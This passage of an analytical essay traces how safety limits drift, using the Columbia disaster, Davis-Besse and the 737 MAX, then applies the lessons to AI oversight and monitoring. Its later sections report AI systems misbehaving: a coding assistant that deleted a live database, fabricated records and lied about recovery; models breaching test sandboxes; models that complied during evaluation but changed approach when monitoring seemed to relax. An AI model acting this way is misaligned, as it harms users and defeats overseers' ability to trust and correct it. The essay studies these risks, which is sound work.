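NASA's headquarters safety office told the same review that the ramps had a 99% probability of not shedding foam. It had calculated this from 61 flights, apparently counting STS-112 as one loss among 122 left and right ramps. The period began just after the STS-50 loss, so it left out all three earlier losses that NASA knew about. Including the right ramp, which had never failed, halved the loss rate. The calculation also counted every flight without usable pictures as a flight without foam loss.

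Bryan O'Connor, NASA's most senior safety official, challenged the tank project's argument. Reviewers then agreed to call foam an "accepted risk" instead of "not a safety-of-flight issue". In doing so, they acknowledged that foam could endanger the orbiter, but the new label required no repair or test, and managers signed the certificate for launch. STS-113 launched at night, and NASA got no pictures showing whether its ramp stayed intact.

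Because the foam loss on STS-112 was classified only as an action, the readiness review for STS-107 was not required to discuss it and did not do so. Classifying it as an anomaly would have forced managers either to delay the next flight or to defend the decision to fly.

### The requests for pictures of Columbia's wing

Engineers spotted the strike on film on 17 January 2003, the day after launch. One tracking camera had lost sight of *Columbia*, a second was out of focus, and a third showed only the top of the wing. The engineers had never seen such a large piece hit an orbiter so late in its ascent, so they wanted military telescopes or satellites to photograph the wing in orbit.

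NASA and its contractors formed a Debris Assessment Team to work out the damage. A Boeing engineer used a program called Crater, which calculated how deeply a projectile would penetrate a tile. Engineers had tested Crater on pieces of up to 3 cubic inches, and the foam was about 1,200 cubic inches. The engineer had used Crater only twice before and had doubts about applying it here. Boeing had just moved responsibility for Crater to Houston, and nobody consulted the company's more experienced specialists in California.

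Crater, the program used to predict tile damage, predicted damage deeper than the tile. The team discounted this because Crater had overestimated damage in tests with small pieces and did not account for the tile's harder bottom layer. For the reinforced carbon panels on the wing's front edge, engineers used a similar formula based on tests with ice. It predicted penetration if the debris hit at more than 15 degrees, and one of the team's scenarios had an angle of 21 degrees. The team judged that foam would do less harm than ice and concentrated on the tiles, but the foam had broken a carbon panel.

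Three separate requests for pictures went up through NASA:

- On 17 January Bob Page, who led the photographic group, asked Wayne Hale, a Shuttle manager at the Kennedy Space Center.
- On 21 January Bob White of United Space Alliance, the contractor that ran most Shuttle operations, telephoned Lambert Austin, who led the integration office.
- The same day, Rodney Rocha, the team's NASA co-chair, emailed his engineering managers asking whether they could "petition (beg)" for outside help.

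Hale and Austin both contacted the Defense Department, which began looking for a way to take the pictures. But neither had first asked Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team. When Austin told her on 22 January, she asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for the images. They said no, and NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it. The Board found that Ham never asked the Debris Assessment Team, which was studying the strike. She said afterwards that she had not known the team wanted pictures.

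The team took the cancellation as a refusal of its own request. A contractor manager told the team's other co-chair, Pam Madera, that NASA would seek pictures only for a "mandatory need", a phrase that most members could not define when the Board asked them. The team needed the pictures to assess the damage, but had to show that the damage was serious before it could get them. Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" but did not send it because he did not want to bypass the chain of command.

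Managers' emails from the same day show that they knew foam could be dangerous. Ham asked whether its low density meant it could never cause serious damage. Austin answered "NO" and named the carbon panels among the critical areas. Calvin Schomburg, a tile specialist whom managers trusted, was not an expert on the carbon panels. He also acknowledged that a large enough piece could lead to the loss of the crew, but he expected only a shallow gouge this time.

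Ham had also looked up the argument for flying STS-113, and on 21 January she told Dittemore, "Rationale was lousy then and still is". Both had attended the review that accepted it. She was largely concerned about the next mission, STS-114, which NASA would have to delay if that argument failed. She thought little could be done for *Columbia*, but nobody had studied the question. After the accident, at the Board's request, NASA worked out how it might have sent *Atlantis* to rescue the crew.

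On 23 January a flight director told *Columbia*'s commander and pilot that there was "absolutely no concern for entry". The next day the Debris Assessment Team presented its findings to so many engineers that some stood in the hallway. The team reported large uncertainties but said its analysis had not shown a safety-of-flight issue. An hour later the Mission Management Team heard a three-minute summary. Ham restated the conclusion as a turnaround issue, and the official minutes omitted the discussion.

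On 26 January, Rocha wrote that the completed analysis showed no safety-of-flight issue, and other structural engineers agreed the next day, though most still wanted the pictures. The managers were therefore not simply ignoring engineers who knew *Columbia* was doomed. Long familiarity with foam had made both groups too ready to believe reassuring estimates, but the managers also blocked the pictures that could have corrected them.

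### Why the reforms after 1986 did not hold

The Presidential Commission had recommended a headquarters safety office with direct authority over safety work throughout NASA. NASA created the office in July 1986 without that authority. Each space centre kept its own safety staff, whose funding came mostly from the programs they checked. Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office criticized this arrangement in 1990, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found it still in place in 2003. The Shuttle program in effect bought safety services and could decide how much to buy. One official at the Johnson Space Center had to give headquarters an independent assessment of his own work.

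Dependence on the program helps explain why safety staff asked few questions in the STS-107 meetings, but it doesn't explain everything. O'Connor worked at headquarters and questioned the foam argument before STS-113, but he had no independent analysis of what foam could do to a wing. During *Columbia*'s flight, when a colleague raised the possibility of getting pictures from the military, he deferred to the Shuttle managers.

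NASA had introduced the in-family label after *Challenger* so that engineers would give more attention to unfamiliar problems, but it also meant that recurring foam damage got less. The main problem-reporting database made this worse because it included foam strikes only if managers had declared them In-Flight Anomalies. Downgrading the STS-112 foam loss to an action therefore excluded it from the data needed to see a trend. The program also had 3,233 waivers for parts whose failure could destroy the orbiter, and more than a third of them had not been reviewed in ten years.

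Meanwhile NASA was cutting costs. The Shuttle's budget lost 40% of its purchasing power in the decade before the accident, as the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reports in its history of the program. In a 1996 contract, NASA handed much of the safety work to United Space Alliance, and it cut its mandatory inspection points by more than half. In 1999 an independent team warned that the program was using past success to justify more risk, and that the desire to save money was weakening its ability to manage risk.

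The schedule tightened as well. To regain credibility with the White House and Congress, NASA had promised to launch Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004. This required ten missions in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date. STS-113 also had to collect a station crew who would exceed their 180-day limit if the flight slipped beyond early December.

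Senior managers denied that there was undue pressure, but many employees told the Board there was, and the Board believed them. It was less sure that the pressure affected particular decisions, saying only that the schedule "may have begun to influence" the handling of the STS-112 strike. In the summer of 2002, with the schedule already tight, NASA had grounded every Shuttle because of technical problems found during maintenance on *Discovery*. Production pressure probably did the most harm when managers already believed a problem was minor, because they saw no reason to spend scarce time on it.

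### How alike were the two accidents?

Sally Ride, the astronaut who had questioned Mulloy about the O-rings in 1986, also served on the *Columbia* board and said she heard "echoes" of *Challenger*. The Board argued that NASA had normalized both kinds of damage in the same way. Both times, alarmed engineers had to prove that the Shuttle was unsafe but lacked the data to do so, and safety staff did not intervene.

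The histories of O-ring damage and foam loss were less alike than the Board's phrase "identical trajectories" suggests. O-ring damage spread to more flights and began to affect the backup seals, but the Board found that foam loss had stayed roughly constant. NASA mainly changed how it labeled the foam loss. NASA had also expected to replace tiles and had budgeted for it before the first flight, so foam damage looked like ordinary maintenance much sooner. The Board found no record of growing alarm about foam comparable to the engineers' memos about the boosters.

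The engineering case for accepting foam was weaker than the case for accepting O-ring erosion, although the Board called both analyses inadequate and did not rank them. Thiokol had calculated a maximum depth of erosion and shown in the laboratory that a ring could survive slightly more. NASA had never tested what bipod foam would do to the front edge of a wing, and its argument for flying STS-113 included no damage limit.

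Some of the Board's parallels depend on an imprecise account of *Challenger*. NASA raised the booster joint from Criticality 1R to 1 in 1982, but the Board says that NASA demoted it from 1 to 1R before the accident, much as it later downgraded foam. The Board also says that NASA lacked good data on how cold affected the O-rings' resilience, although Thiokol had measured this in 1985.

The comparison between Challenger and Columbia is partly Vaughan's own work. It covers only those two disasters and leaves out the problems that NASA tolerated without disaster and those it stopped to fix, so it cannot show how often normalization leads to an accident. The evidence that normalization happened with foam is stronger because it comes from flight reviews, anomaly reports and emails written before anyone knew how the mission would end.

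### Foam on the next flight

NASA removed the foam bipod ramps, installed heaters to keep ice off the fittings, and added cameras to watch the tank. When *Discovery* launched on STS-114 in July 2005, the cameras showed a piece of foam weighing nearly a pound breaking away from a different ramp, which shielded cables and pipes along the side of the tank. Engineers had considered that ramp before the flight and decided to leave it in place.

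The foam missed the orbiter, and the crew came home safely. This time NASA did not count the harmless outcome as a reason to keep flying. It suspended launches for almost a year and removed the ramp before the next mission, in July 2006.

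## When outside regulators relax their own requirements

NASA decided for itself when to relax a standard for the Shuttle. Owners of American nuclear reactors and makers of airliners have to satisfy a government regulator, which does not profit when a reactor runs or an airliner sells. Even so, regulators sometimes relax their requirements for much the same reasons NASA did. Official investigators have described two such cases in detail, involving a corroded reactor in Ohio and the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX.

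### Seven more weeks at Davis-Besse

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects commercial reactors in the United States. In 2001, cracks were found in nozzles at the Oconee plant in South Carolina. These nozzles are vertical tubes that pass through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. If a crack ran far enough around a nozzle, the pressure inside the vessel could shoot the nozzle out of the lid and let cooling water escape.

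On 3 August 2001 the NRC asked the operators of the most susceptible reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. The inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy, which owned the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until the end of March 2002, when it already planned to shut down for refuelling.

According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, NRC staff had good reason to suspect that Davis-Besse was leaking, which the plant's operating rules did not allow. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked and leaking nozzles, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably did too. The NRC had no guidance on when to shut a plant down, so the staff used its guidance on licence changes, which listed five safety principles. In mid-September they concluded that Davis-Besse met only one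 of the five, and later that it probably didn't meet that one either.

The NRC drafted a shutdown order. At the end of November it told FirstEnergy about the order and asked whether the company could do anything to make it unnecessary. The next day FirstEnergy offered to run the reactor 7°F cooler, to name an operator who would start emergency cooling if a nozzle failed, and to shut down by 16 February. The NRC accepted within days. One of its officials regarded the measures as "window dressing". The staff did give weight to the offer of an operator, but learned afterwards that FirstEnergy planned to add the task to someone's regular duties.

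Early in March, workers repairing a cracked nozzle found a hole the size of a pineapple in the reactor vessel's lid. According to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a summary of the NRC task force's findings, the discovery was accidental, and the hole went through more than six and a half inches of carbon steel. Boric acid in the leaking water had eaten the metal away. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held the pressure. It wasn't designed to do that, and it had begun to bulge.

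The corrosion had probably been going on for several years, so an inspection in December would have found much the same hole. Because of the delay, the reactor ran for seven more weeks with only the lining to hold the pressure at that spot.

### A risk above the regulator's own guideline

The NRC estimated the risk of waiting in two steps. It put the chance that a nozzle would fail and cause a loss of coolant at 1 in 50 per year. FirstEnergy supplied the chance that such an accident would damage the reactor core, about 1 in 370. Multiplying the two gives

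0.02 × 0.0027 = 0.000054 per year

or about 1 in 18,500. This roughly doubled the plant's existing estimated risk of core damage. For the seven weeks alone, the NRC calculated an added risk of about 1 in 200,000. (Simple proportion gives something closer to 1 in 140,000.)

Under the guidance the staff had borrowed, the NRC would generally refuse a licence change that added a risk of 1 in 100,000 per year or more. The estimate for Davis-Besse was more than five times that. NRC officials told GAO that they considered the risk acceptable because it would last only seven weeks, and because the agency had at other times allowed much higher risks at other plants. But the NRC also had guidance on relaxing a plant's operating rules, which treated a total added risk above 1 in 2 million as unacceptable, and the risk over the seven weeks was ten times that. When the officials cited other plants, they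 were comparing the risk with earlier exceptions instead of the written guideline, which resembles how NASA argued about the O-rings.

The estimate also left out corrosion, because the staff believed that leaking water would flash into steam and leave behind dry, harmless boric acid. According to *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, the NRC had already agreed with the industry in 1993 that operators would detect a leaking nozzle before it did much damage to the lid. GAO's consultants thought the staff should have known better, since French plants had identified this kind of corrosion during the previous decade. They also thought the estimate's uncertainty, which the NRC never calculated, was probably large enough to make the estimate of questionable value.

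The NRC's inspector general reported in December 2002 that the agency seemed to have informally adopted a standard of "absolute proof" before it would shut down a plant, when a lack of reasonable assurance of safety should have been enough. GAO called this a Catch-22, because the NRC could get proof of a leak only by shutting down the reactor to look. Thiokol's engineers faced a similar demand for proof the night before *Challenger*'s launch, but unlike the NRC, they didn't have the legal power to say no.

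The inspector general also concluded that the NRC had agreed to the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC's chairman, Meserve (2003), replied for the commissioners in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, calling most of these findings "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". He pointed out that the August request had always allowed operators to justify a later date, and that the relevant experts had unanimously agreed that waiting until February raised no significant safety concern. He denied that the NRC required absolute proof or had put money before safety. GAO found no records that settled what the NRC's motive was. The NRC did not explain its decision in writing until a year later, which Meserve conceded was too late.

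The deadline moved openly, under terms the NRC had published, so the change was closer to a waiver than to drift. If the inspector general was right, the amount of evidence the NRC demanded before acting is a better example of drift, because nobody had announced a new standard of proof. The original deadline was easier to move because the NRC had chosen 31 December to give plants five months to prepare, not because of any scientific analysis. Its staff then had to explain why 31 December was safer than 1 January. An operator can always argue for one more day, because no single day makes much difference.

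The NRC's inspection hours also fell by more than a third between 1995 and 2001, and it inspected Davis-Besse less than it might have because it rated the plant's owner a good performer. NRC inspectors there had seen boric acid on the lid but did not recognize what it could mean.

### Who checked the 737 MAX

The FAA, which certifies American aircraft, lets some of the manufacturers' employees do part of that work on its behalf. At Boeing these employees, called authorized representatives, are supposed to put the public's interest ahead of the company's.

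The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down automatically. Faulty data from a single sensor could trigger it. This happened repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and again on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people aboard.

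The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, traces how MCAS got through certification. In June 2013 Boeing employees worried that if they emphasized MCAS as a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact". They planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to Speed Trim, a system already on earlier 737s, and an authorized representative agreed. The description was technically accurate, and Boeing also called MCAS new in some of what it sent the FAA.

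Boeing first designed MCAS to act only in rare situations with the nose pitched steeply upward, as Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, explain in a case study they use to draw lessons for AI companies. At 8 a.m. on 30 March 2016, two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that let it act at lower speeds as well. At 11:16 that morning, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to take MCAS out of the flight manual. The official didn't know about the redesign and said yes. (The House committee could not determine whether the pilot knew about it either.)

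The DOT Office of Inspector General (2020), the watchdog for the department that includes the FAA, later compiled a timeline of the certification. Boeing had failed to submit certification documents on changes that significantly increased the software's ability to lower the nose, according to the summary in AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). Courthouse News reported that FAA staff involved in flight testing had heard about the changes, but the engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft had not.

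That gap inside the FAA is an example of structural secrecy, since it could arise without anyone hiding anything. Boeing's conduct is harder to describe that way. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in internal documents for years but never gave it to the FAA, because no rule specifically required it to.

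While MCAS was growing more powerful, the FAA was handing more of the checking to Boeing. It initially divided 87 certification plans between itself and Boeing. Three years later it had delegated 79 of 91 plans, and by March 2017, when it certified the aircraft, it had delegated them all, according to The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS*. The FAA at first kept the review of MCAS but delegated final approval to Boeing late in the process (Insurance Journal, 2020). It also relied on Boeing to identify significant changes. Boeing did not list MCAS among them, according to Gates (2021) in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*.

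In this case, the main drift was in who did the checking. MCAS still had to be assessed for safety, but the FAA's engineers were working from a description of a weaker system than the one that flew. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, published by the DOT Office of Inspector General in 2021, found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

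### Drift or capture?

Regulatory capture means that a regulator has come to serve the industry it oversees at the public's expense. A captured regulator and a drifting one may approve the same things, so we can't distinguish them by an approval alone. We should expect a captured agency to side with the company even when its own staff have good evidence against doing so. In a drifting agency, we should expect staff to believe that each decision is sound and to defend it by pointing to earlier ones. An agency can also approve something unsafe because it has too few people to check it or makes an honest mistake about the hazard.

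At Davis-Besse, the inspector general's finding about FirstEnergy's costs suggests capture, as does the NRC's invitation to the company to talk it out of the shutdown order. But the NRC had demanded the inspections, and it made FirstEnergy shut down six weeks earlier than the company wanted. The belief that boric acid would dry out harmlessly looks like an honest but avoidable error, which fewer inspection hours may have made harder to correct. The NRC may still have deferred to the company to some extent, but drift and error explain most of what it did.

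Capture is more plausible for the FAA. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure used the term and, as Barkett and colleagues note, found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers. Senate Commerce Committee staff found that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reactions while the agency was recertifying the aircraft. Two of the planes had already crashed by then, so nobody at the FAA could have been relying on an uneventful record.

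However, the FAA's certification engineers could not knowingly have favoured Boeing over evidence they had never seen. Sam Graves and Garret Graves, two senior Republicans on the House committee, argued in AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement* that the FAA had followed its process and that the assumptions behind some decisions needed re-evaluating. The office that oversaw Boeing had just 47 employees, according to World of Aviation. More staff might have caught the redesign, but only if someone had told them to look at MCAS, and the FAA relied on Boeing to do that.

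The delegation itself could be drift or capture, but handing over more of the work as a project matures may be sensible if the regulator has checked the early work and found it good. To tell which happened here, we would need to know why the FAA delegated each plan and whether it ever took one back when the design changed.

### What 33 studies have in common

Two cases can't show how common this is. The broadest survey of the research is *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, by Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023). In February 2021 they searched four databases for terms such as "normalization of deviance" or "risk normalization" and found 147 papers. They kept 33 that applied the idea to safety in industries such as healthcare, oil and gas, rail and aviation. They left out papers that discussed only the Shuttle disasters, and another 20 whose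 full text they could not get.

One of the researchers then read the 33 papers and labelled every passage about the phenomenon. The team grouped the labels into seven recurring factors:

- people getting used to a risk
- production pressure
- badly designed procedures or workplaces
- leadership
- culture
- the absence of bad consequences
- how the organization responds to early warnings

Production pressure came up in 11 of the 14 healthcare papers, but only three of those discussed people getting used to risk, compared with eight of the nine papers on energy and processing plants. Sedlar and colleagues suggest that a medical culture of individual blame may make the subject harder to raise.

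The review is a useful summary of the research, but it is weak evidence about causes. Most of the papers were conceptual articles or studies of past accidents, and 21 of the 33 relied on secondary data. The team used no formal tool to judge the papers' quality, and nobody has tested the resulting model. Most of the papers also study people doing dangerous work, such as nurses and train drivers, rather than their regulators.

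Barkett and colleagues cite the review as having found "consistent evidence of these dynamics in every sector examined". This claims too much, because the reviewers selected papers for discussing normalization. They were almost certain to find it in every sector, and finding it doesn't show how much harm it causes.

### The relaxations nobody investigates

Investigators rarely write long reports about relaxed requirements that did no harm. The NRC told GAO that it used the same process for about 1,500 licensing decisions a year. Many of those presumably relaxed a requirement, but Davis-Besse is the one people still write about. Sedlar and colleagues cite a paper on the oil and gas industry which says that shortcuts rarely lead to serious safety problems and often help companies meet their targets. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases show how drift works, "not how often they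 end in failure".

This objection is serious because a regulator needs to know how often drift leads to a disaster, and accident reports can show only how often drift preceded one. If investigators find signs of drift in eight out of ten accidents, but the same signs appear in eight out of ten harmless relaxations, drift does not help predict accidents.

Once investigators know about a hole in a reactor lid, hindsight makes rust in the old inspection photographs look like a warning. Meserve complained of "Monday-morning quarterbacking", since the staff who agreed to the delay did not know about the corrosion. He had a point about the corrosion, but an auditor in December 2001 could have found two faults in the decision without knowing about it. The risk estimate exceeded the NRC's guideline on the day the staff calculated it, and the file did not include their reasons for accepting it anyway.

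A fair test would start with a list of relaxations compiled before anyone knew their outcomes, such as a random sample of the NRC's licensing decisions. Reviewers who did not know the outcomes would separate the relaxations based on new evidence about the hazard from those based mainly on precedent. They would need a written definition of drift before they started, so that they could not fit it to what they found. Researchers would then follow both groups for years, along with similar requests that the regulator had refused.

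Such a study would have to be large. If relaxations based on evidence led to an accident once in 1,000 times and relaxations based on precedent did so four times as often, researchers would need about 4,300 relaxations of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they also counted anomalies and near misses, and these were ten times as common as accidents, they would need only about 420 of each kind.

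The sample would also include relaxations that turned out well, such as part of the Davis-Besse decision. The NRC's staff had predicted the sort of cracks the nozzles would have and judged that none was likely to fail before mid-February. According to Meserve, FirstEnergy's inspection found cracks within the predicted range, none of which posed an immediate danger. He was defending his own agency, but measured cracks are better evidence than seven weeks without an accident. The staff were apparently right about the hazard they had analysed, but their analysis had left out the way the lid was corroding.

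## How limits on AI delegation could be relaxed

The NRC judged Davis-Besse against published government guidelines. AI developers mostly write the limits on their own systems and run most of the tests for whether a system has crossed them. If such a limit loosened, people outside the company might not notice.

### Who sets and watches the limits

A developer's safety team usually tests new models against the company's safety framework, a published policy stating which capabilities or risks trigger which safeguards. Google DeepMind revised its framework in September 2025 to cover models that might interfere with an operator's ability to direct, modify or shut them down (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, *AI Loss of Control Risk*, 2026). Developers also work with outside evaluators such as Apollo Research, a British company that spent two weeks looking for attacks that a safeguard at the AI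 developer Anthropic would miss. Government institutes test models too, though Britain's AI Security Institute has no regulation to enforce.

The European Union's AI Act puts legal duties on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that a company that follows the voluntary Code of Practice is legally presumed to meet those duties. Loss of control is one of four risks that these companies must always assess, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

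The Code doesn't specify how much loss of control is too much. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, each company writes and justifies its own acceptance criteria, divides the risk into tiers, and describes the safeguards each tier requires. If it finds a model's risk unacceptable, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again. It must notify the Commission's AI Office of its framework and keep a changelog explaining how and why it changed the framework. The changelog would show if a company rewrote a limit, but it wouldn't show if staff kept the limit on paper and compared results with an easier standard, as NASA did with foam loss on the Space Shuttle.

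The experts who led the drafting of this chapter doubted that the AI Office had enough people to follow the latest AI developments. Its staff always had urgent deadlines, so following these developments was "nobody's job".

Tkeshelashvili and her co-authors work at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, and they borrow their method from military intelligence. They list seven indicators of a possible loss of control:

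- scheming
- manipulation
- deception
- self-preservation
- acquiring resources without permission
- competently pursuing the wrong goal
- gradual drift in a model's behaviour

They also propose warning levels from 0 to 5. At Level 1, the indicators appear only in research. Level 2 covers "isolated" incidents in real use, Level 3 covers several incidents with a consistent pattern, and Level 4 covers "widespread" incidents. At Level 5, people can no longer correct or contain the system.

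These words can be read in different ways. One of the institute's own examples is a coding assistant that deleted a company's live database in 2025, made up more than 4,000 user records to hide the damage, and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count this as deception, self-preservation and scheming. As an isolated incident it belongs at Level 2, but it also involves three or more indicators in a single case, concealment and measurable harm, which are all part of their description of Level 4. They don't say which level applies today. Two careful analysts could disagree by two levels, and an organization under pressure to keep going would have a reason to choose the lower one. The meaning of "isolated" could also loosen as use grows, because ten incidents seem like fewer among a million agents than among a thousand.

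Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can run with an automated check that blocks risky actions. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This threshold is exact and easy to audit, but it covers only one session of one tool.

### The share of actions a person reviews

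Suppose a company forbids the share of an agent's actions that engineers read from falling by more than a tenth from one quarter to the next. The company could start at 100% and obey the rule every quarter, yet be reading only 43% after two years and 28% after three. Because the rule compares each quarter only with the one before, it limits the speed of the decline but doesn't stop it. A fixed floor of 50% would have stopped it in the seventh quarter.

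There is some evidence of how people actually change their habits. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code at a time when it asked permission for each action by default. Newer users switched this off and approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions behind them, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.)

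Anthropic sees the move from approving each action to monitoring the agent as a change of strategy. Users who approve every step rarely need to interrupt, while those who let the agent run can watch and step in when something goes wrong. In its view, good oversight requires being able to intervene when it matters, but not approving every action. Growing trust may also have been justified, since the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic's own staff doubled between August and December 2025, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

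Users may have relaxed for the same reason NASA did, because earlier sessions had ended without visible harm. The interruptions are fairly weak evidence that they were still watching for danger. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting. It attributes about 32% of interruptions to users supplying missing technical context or corrections, and 17% to the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users interrupted because they had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. If the same shares hold for experienced users, those users supplied context or corrections in only about 3% of turns.

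The study can't show which interpretation is right because it recorded what users allowed, not what they would have caught. Users who stayed for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting or more skilled from the start.

Later evidence favours the second reading, at least for permission prompts. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of them. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users.

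In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who approved actions one at a time rejected about 60% of those that went beyond what the task required. They let the other 40% or so through even though each participant faced only seven such actions.

In response to its results, Anthropic made the automated check, which had blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, the default for most individual and team subscribers. This looks more like recalibration than drift, because Anthropic had tested the hazard directly and announced the change openly. Users' own settings, however, had been drifting for some time. By June 2026, almost half of command-line Claude Code users had written a standing rule that let some commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive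 sessions started with all permission checks bypassed.

The weak point in Anthropic's case is that it judged the check's safety against "an average user clicking through prompts", who by then approved almost everything. A careful reviewer would have been a harder standard to meet. The check let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the change, since business customers who used the check completed about 25% more code changes.

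Adding human approval to the check wouldn't have helped much, because the testers refused only six of the 116 commands it missed (5%), compared with 15% of those it blocked. People and software tended to miss the same commands, much as cold could stiffen both O-rings in a joint.

### How often people overrule the system

An organization might decide to hand more work to an AI system once people rarely reject or correct what it proposes. Roughly speaking,

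override rate = share of proposals that are wrong × share of wrong proposals that reviewers catch

Suppose 4% of proposals are wrong and experienced reviewers catch three quarters of them. They overrule the system on 3% of proposals, and another 1% are wrong but get through. The organization then loses most of its experienced reviewers, and their replacements catch only a quarter of the wrong proposals. The override rate falls to 1%, while the wrong proposals that get through rise to 3% of all proposals.

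If the organization had kept its reviewers and the system had improved until only 1.3% of proposals were wrong, the override rate would also have fallen to 1%. A rule that allows more delegation once overrides drop below 1.5% would allow it in both cases, though the case where the organization did not keep its reviewers calls for less delegation.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if people at a bank or similar firm approve an agent's proposals as a formality, the agent has more autonomy than the firm's policy states. The paper therefore recommends measuring how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals. It also recommends testing whether reviewers notice planted errors, which the firm blocks before they can do damage. A firm that counts only completed approvals will not notice when its reviewers stop checking proposals properly.

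Past approvals can also become a reason to drop review. A developer of AI tools might offer to automatically approve whatever a user has approved many times before. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeatedly clicking "allow" is not evidence that a user wants the system to make that decision for them in future, since they may just be tired of the prompts.

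### Rule-breaking in tests

A sandbox is an environment where developers can test a model without letting it affect anything else. Suppose a developer deliberately weakens a sandbox to see whether its models will reach outside it. Its new model uses credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3% of scenarios, compared with 40% for the previous model.

Measured against its predecessor, the new model breaks the boundary more than 90% less often, which is a large and valuable improvement. Measured against zero, it does something it isn't supposed to do about once in every 33 scenarios. In 100 independent situations of the same kind, there would be a 95% chance of at least one breach. (The weakened sandbox makes breaches easy, so the tests wouldn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use.)

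If a model is compared with its predecessor, a 3% breach rate can be good news, and nobody has to explain the remaining breaches. A reference point of zero makes every breach an anomaly, so someone has to find out why the model did it or sign a waiver saying why the company should release the model anyway. The company might well release the same model on the same day, but it would have a record of what it accepted and who accepted it.

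No test can prove that a model never breaks a rule. Even 300 scenarios without a breach would leave an upper bound of about 1% on the breach rate. A threshold of zero breaches is therefore more useful for deciding which results need an explanation than as a condition for release.

The developer could also compare its next model with whichever earlier model made it look best. If the next model broke the boundary in 6% of scenarios, that would be twice the latest rate, but the developer could report it as 85% lower than the original 40%. Or it could narrow the definition of an incident, for example by counting only breaches in which the model went on to cause damage. The reported rate might then fall to zero without any change in the model's behaviour. NASA's reported engine failures disappeared in the same way when it stopped counting cracked blades as failures.

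The tests themselves may become less informative. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe experiments by the research group Palisade in which some models complied during an explicit evaluation but changed their approach once monitoring seemed to relax. If a new model recognizes tests better than its predecessor, some of its apparent improvement may not carry over to real use.

AI systems now do part of the grading too. In its February study, Anthropic had Claude rate the risk of Claude's own actions from 1 to 10, because privacy rules prevented staff from reading the underlying data. The company checked the ratings against internal data where it could. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists two relevant hazards: the system under evaluation may influence the evaluation criteria or tools, and automated components may filter all the monitoring data before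 a person sees any of it. If the grader becomes more lenient, the limit can loosen in practice while the number in the policy stays the same.

### How long an institution could run without AI

The seven warning indicators describe how an AI system behaves, so they would not detect the problem in the benefits office from the first section, where the software follows instructions but the managers now rely on it too much to switch it off.

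One way to measure this kind of dependence is to ask how long the office could keep its promises without the software. Suppose 1,000 claims arrive each working day, and the office must decide each one within 20 working days. If clerks can decide c claims a day by hand, the backlog grows by 1,000 − c a day. A new claim has to wait more than 20 days once the backlog exceeds 20c, which happens after

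20c / (1,000 − c) days

| Claims clerks can decide per day | Working days before the office misses its deadline |
|---|---|
| 900 | 180 |
| 800 | 80 |
| 400 | 13 |
| 200 | 5 |

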